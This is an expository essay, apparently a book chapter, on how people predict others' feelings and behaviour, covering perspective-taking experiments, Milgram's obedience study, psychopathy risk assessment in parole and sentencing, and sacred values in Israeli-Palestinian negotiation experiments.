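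The first fifteen experiments used standard tests of how well people read strangers. Participants named the emotion in 24 photographs of faces or postures, chose one of four words for the look in a pair of eyes, or judged which of 20 filmed smiles were fake. In one experiment they watched ten people answer a question and decided who was lying. The researchers asked one group to adopt the perspective of the person on the screen "as if you were that person" and gave a control group no such instruction. The two groups together had 1,103 people.

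The perspective takers reported trying harder to adopt the other person's view, found the tests slightly more difficult and took longer over them. But they scored lower, by 0.26 standard deviations across the pooled experiments (95 per cent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.40). The difference was small. In one typical experiment, the control group named 19.75 of the 24 faces correctly on average and the perspective takers named 19.06. The results were also inconsistent, as the perspective takers scored significantly lower in three of 16 comparisons and significantly higher in one. They scored higher on the fake smiles test, which had produced the largest loss one experiment earlier.

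A photograph reveals little about a stranger, so the next nine experiments used people who knew something about each other. Couples, and strangers who had just had a short conversation, predicted each other's ratings of activities such as bowling, or of films, sexist jokes and works of art. Some predicted opinions, such as whether the other person would like to spend a year in London or Paris. In the last of the nine, business students acted out a performance appraisal and guessed what the other party thought of the manager's chances of promotion. The perspective takers' guesses were further from the real answers than the other participants' guesses, by 0.16 standard deviations. The groups did not differ significantly in the number of exactly correct guesses or in the correlation between guesses and real answers.

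Perspective taking slightly lowered people's confidence when they judged strangers on a screen, but had no reliable effect when they knew the other person. People who knew each other were far too confident with or without perspective taking. In one experiment, the control group thought they had predicted about 13 of their partner's 21 opinions exactly, but they had predicted only about 5.

Across all 25 experiments, perspective taking reduced accuracy by a pooled 0.23 standard deviations, and Eyal and colleagues could not explain why. Overthinking did not seem to be the cause, because a group told to think especially hard did no worse than the control group, and a group told to trust their intuitions did significantly worse.

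The experiments tested whether deliberately imagining another person's perspective adds anything to what people do anyway. The control groups were also trying to work out what other people thought and felt, and many of them presumably did so by simulation, so the results don't show that imagination is useless. The tests of accuracy covered only feelings, lies, tastes and opinions, and participants never had to predict what another person would do.

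### Less egocentric but no more accurate

Perspective taking did reduce egocentric error on one task, an adult version of the test with the puppet Maxi. In this version, a girl called Vicki leaves her violin in a blue container, and her sister moves it to a red one while Vicki is out. In one experiment, the control group put the chance that Vicki would look in the red container first at 39 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the perspective takers. The reduction was significant when the data from four experiments were pooled.

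Eyal and colleagues stress that becoming less egocentric is different from becoming more accurate. Suppose a woman rates three activities from 1 to 7 and wants to predict two other people's ratings. Her husband shares most of her tastes, and a new colleague shares few of them. She can project, which means predicting that both people will give the same ratings she did, or she can remind herself that other people differ from her and move each prediction two points away from her own rating.

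| Activity | Her own rating | Her corrected prediction | Husband's rating | Colleague's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 6 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gardening | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Visiting family | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

If she projects her own ratings onto her husband, she is wrong by a third of a point on average, and the correction increases that error to 1.7 points. For the colleague, the correction reduces her average error from 3 points to 1. Her predictions have become less egocentric by the same amount in both cases, but she has learned nothing about either person, because she would have made the same predictions for anybody.

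Something like the husband's case occurred in a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch, in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better if they had given their own. Eyal and colleagues also asked some participants to assume that the other person saw everything as they did. These participants became considerably more egocentric but not significantly less accurate.

Earlier studies often paired buyers with sellers, or Republicans with Democrats, because their views were known to differ. In such pairs, anyone who projects less of their own view onto the other person will automatically predict that person better. The same applies to an intelligence analyst who stops assuming that a foreign leader reasons as she does, an error called mirror imaging. She still has to find out in which direction the leader differs from her, and by how much.

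### Asking instead of imagining

In the final experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements. The couples had been together for ten years on average. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others spent about five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as seen through the partner's eyes. The rest spent the time asking their partner about all or half of the statements. These conversations didn't use the numerical scale, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into a rating.

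Predictors in the control group, who chose their own strategy, got 4.9 answers exactly right on average. Those who imagined their partner's day got 4.0, and their guesses were significantly further from the truth than the control group's. Those who asked their partner about every statement got 8.6, and the two groups that asked about half got 7.4 and 6.4. Every group believed it had got between 12 and 15 right, and predictors who had asked their partner were hardly more confident than those who had not.

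Unsurprisingly, people predict an answer better after hearing it. The benefit was limited to the statements the couple had discussed, because the researchers had chosen statements that were largely unrelated to one another. Parole boards and diplomats usually want to know about something they cannot ask about, or that the other party has a reason to lie about, so they need to know how much an answer on one subject helps predict an answer on another. It may not help much. *Surrogate utility estimation by long-term partners and unfamiliar dyads* reports that familiarity predicted how accurately people judged each other's preferences about lifestyle, but not about health.

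When we can't ask a person how they would feel, someone else's experience may help us predict it. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009), Gilbert and colleagues asked people to predict their own feelings about an event, either by imagining it or by learning how one other person had reacted to it. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes female students who were about to go on a five-minute speed date. Some used the man's photograph and profile to predict how much they would enjoy the date. Others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. Yet 75 per cent of the women thought the profile would have been the better guide.

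In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal their personality type. Half read descriptions of the three possible types and predicted how they would feel about being assigned each. The other half learned only how one student had felt on receiving the least flattering result. Everyone then received that result. The students who had relied on another person's reaction made errors in predicting their own feelings that were 63 per cent smaller than those of the other group.

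Only 25 women made forecasts in the dating study, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The women also read the other woman's report before meeting the man, so it could have influenced how much they enjoyed the date and been partly self-fulfilling. But according to a grant report to the National Science Foundation, the investigators replicated the result in Korea, and also found that reports from friends were no more useful than reports from strangers, although people expected them to be.

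Using a stranger's report to predict one's own reaction is close to statistical prediction from a sample of one. It works because most people enjoy and dislike much the same things. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* notes that the method works poorly where reactions vary widely. A stranger's report would be a bad guide for the patients in Danziger's studies, who were born unable to feel pain, unless the stranger also had the condition.

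### Where perspective taking helps

Imagining another viewpoint works for some purposes. Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, had people look at a grid in which a 6 and a 9 lay on their sides. To tell which was which, they had to take the viewpoint of a figure sitting at one edge of the grid. After practising this, people could press buttons according to the figure's left and right as easily as their own, and the effect lasted about as long as the practice had. But the screen showed everything they needed to work out the figure's view, whereas a person's position doesn't reveal her taste in jokes.

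Emotions are harder to judge, even when the observer has a lot of information. In *Different faces of empathy*, Israelashvili, Sauter and Fischer (2020) showed people two- to three-minute videos of women describing a real bad experience, such as signs that a partner was cheating. Viewers rated how strongly the speaker felt each of ten emotions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the speaker's own. In the first of four studies, viewers who imagined how the speaker felt were no more accurate than viewers who imagined how they would feel in her situation. A later study added a group that received no instructions, and the researchers again concluded that perspective taking did not help.

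The researchers had expected viewers who had been through something similar to judge the speaker's emotions more accurately, but those viewers were less accurate. In the fourth study, they were also more distressed by the video, which partly explained their lower accuracy. The researchers could not assign people their past experiences, so some other difference between the viewers may have contributed to the result. Still, the finding complicates the idea that a shared feeling helps an observer. For example, someone whose own partner cheated may remember her own reaction too vividly to notice that the speaker is more confused than angry.

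Unlike the experiments above, *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness* (Payne, Bird and Catmur, 2025) compares people who share values with people who don't, using answers from an American opinion survey. Participants learned how a real respondent had answered one question and predicted that person's answer to a related one on a five-point scale. They were exactly right 44 per cent of the time when they agreed with the respondent on the first question and 38 per cent when they disagreed. Their confidence barely differed, at 73 and 71 out of 100.

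The researchers then told some participants which of their predictions were wrong and what the right answers were. This made them less confident but no more accurate when predicting other respondents' answers. In a second experiment, participants learned whether each prediction was right and could revise it, and their accuracy about those respondents improved. Some improvement was inevitable, since ruling out one answer left only four options. Payne and colleagues had also picked respondents who gave the most common answers, so anyone with the survey's figures could easily have predicted more accurately than the participants without imagining themselves in another person's place.

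*How Different, or Different How?* (2026), a study of dialogue systems that present people with alternative views, seems to contradict this. Its participants correctly identified a viewpoint's position on 56 per cent of topics where they agreed with it and 51 per cent where they disagreed, which was not a significant difference. But the second figure is based on only 43 judgements, and a gap as large as the one Payne and colleagues found is well within the margin of error. Participants did worst on topics where they were neutral themselves, with 24 per cent correct compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing, though this result is based on only 45 judgements. When the viewpoint was neutral and they were not, they got 42 per cent right, which did not differ significantly from their accuracy where they agreed with it.

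Perspective taking can also change how people behave without making them better at getting what they want. In bargaining experiments reported in *Measured but not induced perspective-taking predicts success in coalition Formation* (2025), people instructed to take others' perspectives made more offers that favoured others, but did not earn more. Only those who actively engaged in perspective taking earned more, and they may have been better negotiators to begin with.

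### Imagining hunger, cold and embarrassment while calm

People's own state also affects how well they imagine someone else's. George Loewenstein introduced the term "hot-cold empathy gap" for the difficulty that people in a calm, or "cold", state have in judging people who are hungry, afraid, in pain or embarrassed. Samuel and colleagues list thirst and discomfort among the states that people wrongly assume others share.

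Van Boven and Loewenstein (2003) asked people at a gym to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. Some answered before exercising and others just afterwards. Those who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst, although both groups were asked about the same hikers.

With David Dunning, the same researchers studied embarrassment in 2005 by offering people money to mime or dance in front of an audience. Participants overestimated how willing others would be to perform, and did so more when their own offer was hypothetical than when it was real. Their predictions about others were also more closely related to their predictions about themselves than to their ideas about what others would be thinking.

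This looks like simulation. A run should barely change what a person knows about dehydration, so a theory-theorist has to say that thirst makes some of that knowledge easier to recall. Unlike most egocentric errors, the gap also has a predictable direction, so a calm forecaster can correct for it by assuming that fear or hunger will affect people more than she can easily imagine.

Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth found a limit to this projection in 2012. People who were outdoors in winter gave higher estimates of how much the cold would bother another person than people indoors did. But when they believed that the other person held opposing political views, being cold themselves made no difference to their estimates. People may stop simulating those they regard as different, even when the difference is irrelevant to the feeling in question, as political views presumably are to feeling cold.

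### Milgram's experiment and the argument from error

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram had an experimenter order volunteers to give a man in another room an electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks appeared to increase in steps of 15 volts up to 450, but they were fake, and the man was working with Milgram. Before publishing, Milgram described the procedure to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people in a hundred would continue to 450 volts. Their average answer was 1.2. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men (65 per cent) continued to 450 volts. A group of psychiatrists later guessed that about one person in a thousand would do so. When Milgram asked people what they would do themselves, they all expected to stop well before the end.

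Philosophers base the "argument from error" on such mistakes. Suppose the students predicted the volunteers' behaviour by running their own decision-making on the volunteers' situation. Unless the students were far more defiant than the volunteers, most of them would have obeyed in that situation, so most of their simulations should have ended in obedience, but hardly any did. Stich and Nichols used this argument against simulation theory, with examples such as the lottery tickets and the mug. A theory-theorist's simple explanation for all these cases is that people hold a false or incomplete theory of human behaviour.

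In her 2005 paper *Against Simulation*, Rebecca Saxe extended the argument by maintaining that people's errors about other minds follow patterns that a mistaken theory would produce. For example, in a study of married couples by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, spouses expected their partners to claim too much credit for good things in the marriage and too little blame for bad ones. In fact, people tended to claim too much responsibility for both. The spouses would have predicted this better if they had asked themselves what they would claim, but they seem to have relied on a general belief that people are self-serving. Eyal and colleagues mention a similar result from competitive negotiations, where taking an opponent's perspective made people overestimate how selfish the opponent would be.

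Simulationists reply that people may predict behaviour using the same mental processes that produce it, but that these forecasters started from the wrong inputs. Milgram's students heard a short description in a comfortable room. They probably imagined an order to electrocute somebody rather than a calm man in a lab coat asking for 15 volts more than last time, so their simulations would have left out the pressure and its effects.

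The work on hot and cold states supports this reply, because it shows that people overlook such pressures even when someone has described the situation to them. An experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley, which Eyal and colleagues describe, also supports it. People guessed how someone had felt about a series of emotive pictures, either by watching a video of the person's face or by looking at the same pictures. Those who saw the pictures were much more accurate, apparently because their own reactions to them were a good guide to the other person's.

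Failed predictions are too easily blamed on poor inputs, so researchers have to test that explanation by supplying better inputs and seeing whether the predictions improve. The people who watched the lottery tickets being sold on videotape saw what the seller saw, and they still failed to predict the effect of choosing one's own ticket. In 1979, Günter Bierbrauer showed people a re-enactment of Milgram's experiment, and they too underestimated how many would obey. The explanation does not fit the married couples at all, since few situations are more familiar to them than their own marriage.

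The reply therefore probably explains part of Milgram's result, and the argument from error refutes only the view that people predict others by simulation alone. But the reply also implies an important limit on simulation as a way to forecast behaviour. If a forecaster cannot tell in advance which details of a situation will matter, she has to learn this from something other than her imagination.

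The psychiatrists Milgram consulted expected most people in his obedience experiment to refuse to go past 150 volts. Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in 2006, stopping it once people showed whether they would go past that point. 70 per cent were willing to, compared with 82.5 per cent who had gone on in Milgram's comparable version.

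## Forecasting what people with psychopathy will do

Parole boards and courts often have a harder task than the psychiatrists Milgram consulted, who were forecasting how ordinary volunteers would behave. Some of the offenders they assess seem to feel little fear, guilt or concern for other people, a combination of traits that psychologists call psychopathy. A board member who imagines himself in such an offender's position will probably assume that the offender has a conscience. The main alternative is statistical prediction, which starts from how often similar people have reoffended.

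### What the Psychopathy Checklist measures

Most research on offenders identifies psychopathy with psychologist Robert Hare's revised Psychopathy Checklist (PCL-R). An evaluator interviews the offender, reads his records and rates him on 20 items. Each item scores 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. Researchers often treat 30 as the threshold for psychopathy. DeMatteo, Hart and colleagues (2020), in *Statement of Concerned Experts on the Use of the Hare Psychopathy Checklist*, call this threshold arbitrary. Most studies suggest that psychopathic traits vary by degree, with no natural line between psychopaths and everyone else.

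Eighteen of the items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers a callous and remorseless way of treating people, and includes superficial charm. Factor 2 covers an unstable and antisocial way of life, and includes past crimes. Factor 1 has eight items, worth 16 points, so a man can reach a total of 30 with only 6 of those 16. A high total is therefore weak evidence that he lacks a particular feeling. Male offenders with high Factor 1 scores tend to react less to threats, but neither Factor 2 scores nor total scores predict this.

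Psychiatrists and psychologists also dispute the category. According to *Personality disorders and violence*, some forensic psychiatrists do not accept psychopathy as a valid condition, and Lilienfeld and colleagues consider relying on total scores no longer defensible. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* describes growing opposition to the traditional claims that psychopathic people are exceptionally dangerous, that treatment hardly helps them and that they cannot reason properly about morality. Forecasters depend mainly on the first claim, which researchers can test by following offenders and recording what they do.

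### Judging by impression

Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men from Canadian federal prisons. They expected psychopathic offenders to succeed in getting conditional release despite their records, and then to do badly in the community. The psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to be granted release. *Get out of jail early in Canada*, in Maclean's, reports that the researchers classed 90 of the men as psychopaths. These men were more likely to reoffend and tended to be back in prison after one year, compared with two for the others.

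If the boards were trying to release the men least likely to reoffend, they would have done better to ignore the applicants' personalities. The researchers suspect that psychopathic men charmed the boards. If so, the boards made a kind of egocentric error, because most people who show remorse convincingly do feel it. But a review of files cannot establish what persuaded a board, and the psychopathic men may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to charm.

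The pattern also differed among 207 sex offenders from a treatment centre in Massachusetts. Their Factor 1 scores, which reflect charm, had no overall relation to parole boards' decisions. Men with higher Factor 2 scores were more likely to get gradual release, a surprising result that charm does not explain.

There is other evidence that offenders can talk their way to a better assessment. *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk* (Olver, Stockdale and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which jail detainees tried to make a good impression during risk assessments. Those with moderate to high Factor 1 scores were better at hiding their antisocial behaviour and lowering their scores. The paper also cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier studies) in which checklist scores predicted antisocial behaviour slightly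 better when evaluators had used only files than when they had also interviewed the offender (0.60 against 0.52 standard deviations). One might have expected the interviews to improve prediction.

### How risk tools work

To build a simple risk tool, researchers follow a large group of released offenders and record who commits another violent offence. They look for facts known at release, such as age and previous violence, that distinguish the reoffenders from the rest. They assign points to each fact and work out what share of the men with each total reoffended. When a new offender comes up for release, an assessor adds up his points and looks up the share for his total.

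Actuarial tools produce a forecast by formula. Others use structured professional judgement, in which the assessor must consider a fixed list of risk factors but makes the final classification herself. In unstructured judgement, she decides what to consider and how much it matters.

*Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues, is the largest recent comparison of the two methods. It covers 31 studies that tested both directly, with 45,673 judgements in all. Total scores on the tools predicted violent offending, sexual offending and offending of any kind significantly better than unstructured judgement. According to a Palo Alto University overview of recent meta-analyses, actuarial tools and structured judgement perform about equally well.

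In the same overview, an average of only 41 per cent of the people whom tools for violent offending classed as high risk went on to offend violently, while 91 per cent of those classed as low risk did not. Some of the underlying research is also weak. Of 50 studies that followed patients after discharge, 49 had a high risk of bias, and 47 measured violence and crime mostly by new recorded offences, which leave out offences the police never hear about.

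Hare designed the PCL-R to measure personality, but assessors often use it to forecast crime. *Psychopathy and dangerousness*, Carlo Garofalo and others' review of earlier meta-analyses, found an overall correlation of 0.28 between psychopathy and outcomes such as violent reoffending and self-reported aggression, based on about 77,000 people. The correlation would be this size if 64 of every 100 high scorers and 36 of every 100 low scorers became violent. For violence inside institutions, *Predicting Institutional Violence* (Schmid, García-López and colleagues, 2025) cites a recent review that found small to medium differences of 0.28 to 0.54 standard deviations.

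### Why a valid tool mislabels so many people

The share of a tool's warnings that prove correct depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the behaviour is in the whole group. Olver and colleagues cite a study that followed 1,659 convicted homicide offenders in Texas prisons for an average of 22 months, during which 8.3 per cent committed an assault that broke prison rules.

Suppose a tool flags 70 per cent of the men who will commit such an assault (its hit rate) and 30 per cent of the men who will not (its false-alarm rate), which is more accurate than the PCL-R. Among 1,000 prisoners, 83 will commit such an assault. The tool flags 58 of them, along with 275 of the 917 who will not. Only 17 per cent of the 333 men it flags will therefore commit one.

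The Texas researchers also counted potentially violent acts, which were more common, and assaults that caused serious injury, which were rarer. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, the results for 1,000 prisoners are:

| Behaviour | Men who will do it | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged men who will do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potentially violent act | 273 | 191 | 218 | 47% |
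| Assault | 83 | 58 | 275 | 17% |
| Assault causing serious injury | 24 | 17 | 293 | 5% |

The tool is still informative. Of the 667 men it does not flag for assault, 25 (about 4 per cent) will commit one, so a flagged man is more than four times as likely to do so as an unflagged one. A prison governor could use this difference to decide where to put extra staff. But anyone who treats every flagged man as a future attacker will be wrong about five out of six of them. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but would also miss more of the men who will attack someone.

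In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke calculated such wide margins of error for individuals that they thought professionals should perhaps avoid actuarial tools altogether when a decision has serious consequences. Olver and colleagues reply that insurers and weather forecasters apply group figures to single cases all the time. They add that the calculation misused a formula meant for samples. A man will either reoffend or not, so it makes no sense to put a margin of error around his outcome. The uncertainty is in the rate among men like him, which researchers can estimate fairly closely. For a PCL-R score of 25, one analysis put the rate of reoffending between 38 and 50 per cent.

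Olver and colleagues make the stronger argument. It is legitimate to tell a court that a man has a 17 per cent chance of assaulting someone, provided he resembles the men the figure came from. The court still has to decide whether that risk is high enough to justify what it plans to do to him.

### Raters hired by opposing sides

A score is useful only if different evaluators would give roughly the same one. Researchers measure this agreement with a statistic on which 1 is perfect. Hare's manual reports 0.86 for male offenders rated by a single evaluator, but DeMatteo and colleagues describe much lower agreement in American hearings on whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences end. In 29 cases where two evaluators had scored the same man, it was only 0.58. Prosecution experts gave scores of 30 or more in nearly half of the cases, and defence experts did so in fewer than a tenth.

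Lawyers may choose experts who tend to give the scores they want. To test whether taking a side also changes the scores, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files. They randomly assigned the experts to believe they were working for the prosecution or the defence. Each expert met for 10 to 15 minutes with a lawyer supposedly representing that side, then scored four offenders on the PCL-R. For three of the four, the prosecution's experts gave significantly higher scores than the defence's, by 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations.

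Olver and colleagues, including Hare, who receives royalties from the checklist, reply that the evaluators and the legal system are at fault. Pooling studies from real cases, they found an average agreement of 0.70, with 0.65 in the United States and 0.83 in Canada. Other risk tools produce similar disagreement in American hearings, and evaluators with formal training agree more. These findings suggest that the problem can be reduced, but that does not help a defendant whose score comes from an expert hired by the other side. In Murrie's experiment, the experts' scores shifted after one short meeting, even though there was no long case or real client.

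### Psychopathy scores and the death penalty

In Texas, a jury considering a death sentence must decide whether there is a probability that the defendant would commit further violent crimes. The alternative to execution is usually life in prison, so in a 2020 statement DeMatteo and twelve other experts argue that the relevant question is whether the defendant would be seriously violent in a high-security prison. They conclude that the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) "cannot and should not" be used to predict this. They cite a 2005 meta-analysis that found a correlation of only 0.17 between checklist scores and physical violence in institutions, and they add that calling a defendant a psychopath may make jurors more willing to sentence him to death.

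Olver and colleagues object that a correlation is lower when the behaviour is rare, so 0.17 understates how well the PCL-R separates violent prisoners from the rest. By their calculation, the two groups differ by at least a third of a standard deviation. They also point out that purpose-built tools do about as well as the PCL-R, and that the statement sets no standard of accuracy for any tool to meet. They do not recommend basing a categorical prediction on any single tool.

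In *Death Is Different* (2020), DeMatteo and colleagues defended their conclusion and dismissed much of this new evidence as irrelevant to serious violence by men convicted of capital crimes. Hare, Olver and colleagues replied in *The PCL-R and Capital Sentencing* (2020) that the statement also relied on evidence from other groups. Its evidence about disagreement between raters came from hearings on sex offenders, and as far as they knew, none of the studies in the 2005 meta-analysis involved prisoners facing execution.

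The two sides disagree less about the numbers than their language suggests. DeMatteo and colleagues go too far when they describe the literature as "proof of absence", since a correlation of 0.17 is small but not zero. But the low base rate supports them on the practical question, because even the better tool in the example would be wrong about roughly 19 of every 20 men it flagged as likely to commit an assault causing serious injury. The other side replies that alternative tools are no better, but that is a reason to keep those tools out of the jury room too.

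### Forecasting without explaining

A high score on a psychopathy checklist can predict violence even if a lack of fear or remorse is not the cause. Past offences raise the score, and people who have offended before are more likely to offend again. If past offences account for most of the checklist's predictive power, then saying that a man attacked someone because he is a psychopath may mean little more than that he had attacked people before.

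Much of the evidence suggests that the psychopathy checklist's items on lifestyle and antisocial behaviour (Factor 2) predict violence better than its interpersonal and emotional items (Factor 1). Schmid and colleagues report that several meta-analyses found this for violence in institutions. In one study, the items on antisocial behaviour were the strongest predictor, and the other items added less once these were included. Among 153 men released from prison in Argentina, the interpersonal and emotional items predicted violent reoffending hardly better than chance, while the lifestyle and antisocial items did somewhat better.

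Olver and colleagues found a counterexample among 385 men in a maximum-security prison. After they adjusted for age, previous violence and other differences, Factor 1 predicted disciplinary reports and Factor 2 did not. Nearly all the men had long antisocial histories, so those histories could do little to distinguish them. Callousness may therefore matter most when forecasters compare men with similar records. Some researchers link the interpersonal traits to violence that serves a purpose, such as getting money, and the impulsive traits to violence when provoked.

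Schmid's study tested the checklist outside the countries where most of the research took place. The team scored 114 men in a Mexico City prison and followed them for three months. Total scores, Factor 2 scores and the interpersonal items predicted violence, but the items on emotional coldness did not. In an earlier study of 424 men in an American jail, total scores predicted violence among the other groups but not among the Latin American inmates.

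A forecast can be accurate without explaining the behaviour it predicts, but it can easily fail when conditions change. For example, the rate of violence in one prison is a poor guide to what a prisoner will do under a different regime. To predict that, a forecaster needs some idea of what the prisoner wants and what would deter him, which a total psychopathy score does not provide.

### How people with psychopathy predict others

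People high in psychopathic traits also have to predict others whose guilt and concern they may not share. Yet the review *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* lists several studies in which psychopathic adults, or young people with callous traits, had no substantial difficulty working out what others felt, although their brains sometimes responded differently during the task. Dolan (2025), in *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability*, reports that adults who described themselves as more callous did better than others on a test of interpreting social situations.

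People with psychopathy do seem to lack the usual emotional response to another person's pain. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned the brains of 121 prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Imagining another person in pain did not evoke empathy in the high scorers. Danziger's patients, by contrast, had never felt pain but still responded when they saw someone else suffer.

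In 2018 Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers asked whether psychopathic prisoners take another person's viewpoint automatically or only when they have a reason to. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018), which quotes an article in The Atlantic, describes the task. Prisoners looked at a picture of a human avatar with dots in front of it and sometimes behind it, and had to confirm how many dots either they or the avatar could see.

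Suppose there is one dot in front of the avatar and one behind it, so the prisoner sees two dots and the avatar sees one. When the counts differ, people are slower to report the avatar's count because their own view interferes (egocentric interference). They are also slower to report their own count, although the avatar's view is then irrelevant. Psychologists call this altercentric interference, and many take it as a sign that people register another's viewpoint without meaning to.

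The psychopathic prisoners had the usual amount of egocentric interference and could report the avatar's view accurately when asked, but they lacked the normal altercentric interference. According to Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018), this deficit was also linked to the number of assault charges against them.

Counting dots is very different from recognising guilt or fear, and the link with assault charges does not show that one caused the other. Some psychologists also doubt that altercentric interference comes from taking the avatar's perspective, since an avatar facing one way may just draw attention in that direction, as an arrow would. The finding that psychopathic prisoners can take another person's perspective when asked is better supported, because it agrees with the other studies.

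According to Medical Xpress (2018), Baskin-Sommers suggests that psychopathic people can consider what others are thinking but do so only when it serves a specific goal. Release is such a goal, so a prisoner at a release hearing has a strong reason to work out what the board hopes to hear. He doesn't need to feel remorse to know that the board is looking for it.

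## Offering money for sacred land: an experiment with Israelis and Palestinians

A diplomat who negotiates with a religious settler or a refugee has usually felt similar anger and grief herself, but she has difficulty with the other person's values. She may think of land, money and security as things people trade at some rate, while the other person believes one of them should not be traded for anything.

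In the ordinary economic model of choice, every good has a price. A man who refuses £300,000 for his house may accept £400,000, and if he refuses that too, he is probably holding out for more. A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for any amount of money or comfort. Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, gives both a secular example, the presumption of innocence, and a religious one, God's commandments. Psychologists call an exchange of something sacred for something ordinary a taboo trade-off. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) confronted people with trade-offs that put a price on sacred values. The participants responded with moral outrage and tried to cleanse themselves of the thought.

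Most of the early experiments used American students and imaginary cases. Ginges, Atran and colleagues instead questioned people who would have to live with the result of a real negotiation (*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, 2007).

### Three versions of each peace deal

The researchers surveyed 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Many of the settlers would have to leave their homes if a Palestinian state were created. The refugees claim a "right of return" to the homes and lands that Palestinians left in 1948 in what is now Israel.

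Each group considered two hypothetical deals. A third of the participants, chosen at random, read a version in which their own side made a painful concession in exchange for peace. Another third read the same deal with a material incentive added. The rest read the original deal with a symbolic concession by the other side, which the researchers designed to have no material value. One deal for each group went as follows:

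| Group | Concession | Added incentive | Added symbolic concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up the right of return | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel renounces its claim to the West Bank, which it regards as sacred |
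| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years | Israel formally renounces the same claim to the West Bank |

The settlers' deal already kept every refugee out of Israel, so the Palestinians' symbolic concession would have changed nothing on the ground.

All the participants opposed the compromises. To find those who opposed them absolutely, the researchers asked whether a compromise could ever be acceptable if the benefits were great enough. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. By similar tests, 54 per cent of the students held both Jerusalem and the right of return sacred, and more than 80 per cent of the refugees held the right of return sacred.

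As an economist would expect, the incentive made participants who did not hold the issue sacred less angry, less disgusted and less supportive of violent opposition to the deal. Among those who did hold it sacred, the incentive increased anger, disgust and support for violence. This happened in all three groups.

The symbolic concession had the opposite effect. Among participants who held the issue sacred, it roughly halved the odds that students would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that refugees would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. It cut the settlers' odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters, although the drop in their average support was of only borderline statistical significance. The concession did not make these participants more confident that the deal would work, so it apparently mattered to them for its own sake.

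Resentment at taking an enemy's money doesn't seem to explain why the offers backfired, because the settlers' money came from the United States and the refugees' from the United States and Europe. In the second deal for each of these groups, the incentive was a life of peace and prosperity without fear of attack, with no payment, and it backfired too.

### Why a cost-benefit forecast points the wrong way

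Suppose an analyst wants to predict how a settler will react to each version of the deal. She adds up what it is worth to him and expects him to be angrier the lower the total. On an invented scale, peace is worth 40 points to him, losing the land is worth −100, and the money is worth 20. The deal totals −60 without the money and −40 with it. She predicts that he will refuse both versions, but that the money will make him less angry. At worst, she expects it to make no difference, since he could give it away.

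She might fix this by treating the land as infinitely valuable. Her model would then correctly predict that he refuses every offer, but it would still fail to predict that the offer that includes money makes him angrier.

To get the direction right, she has to count the exchange itself as a cost. If *P* is the value of peace to him, *L* the value of the land, *M* the value of the money and *S* the value of a symbolic concession, she can write the value of a deal as

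*P* − *L* + *M* − *kM* + *S*

where *k* measures how much each unit of money offends him as payment for the land. For a settler who does not hold the land sacred, *k* is zero. If *k* is between 0 and 1, money still helps, though less than its face value suggests. Above 1 it backfires. With *k* at 2 and a symbolic concession worth 25 points, the three models give these results:

| Version of the deal | Everything has a price | Land is infinitely valuable | Payment offends |
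|---|---|---|---|
| Concession alone | −60 | Refuses | −60 |
| With money | −40 | Refuses, no angrier | −80 |
| With symbolic concession | −60 | Refuses, no less angry | −35 |

An analyst who adds terms after seeing the answers can fit almost any result, so the model is useful only if it predicts something new. One prediction is that larger sums should offend more. Ginges and colleagues' experiment could not test this because it compared an incentive with no incentive. *Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict*, by Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, describes an experiment that tested something similar. Palestinians thought it inappropriate for a martyr's family to ask for compensation, and the more the family asked for, the more inappropriate they thought it.

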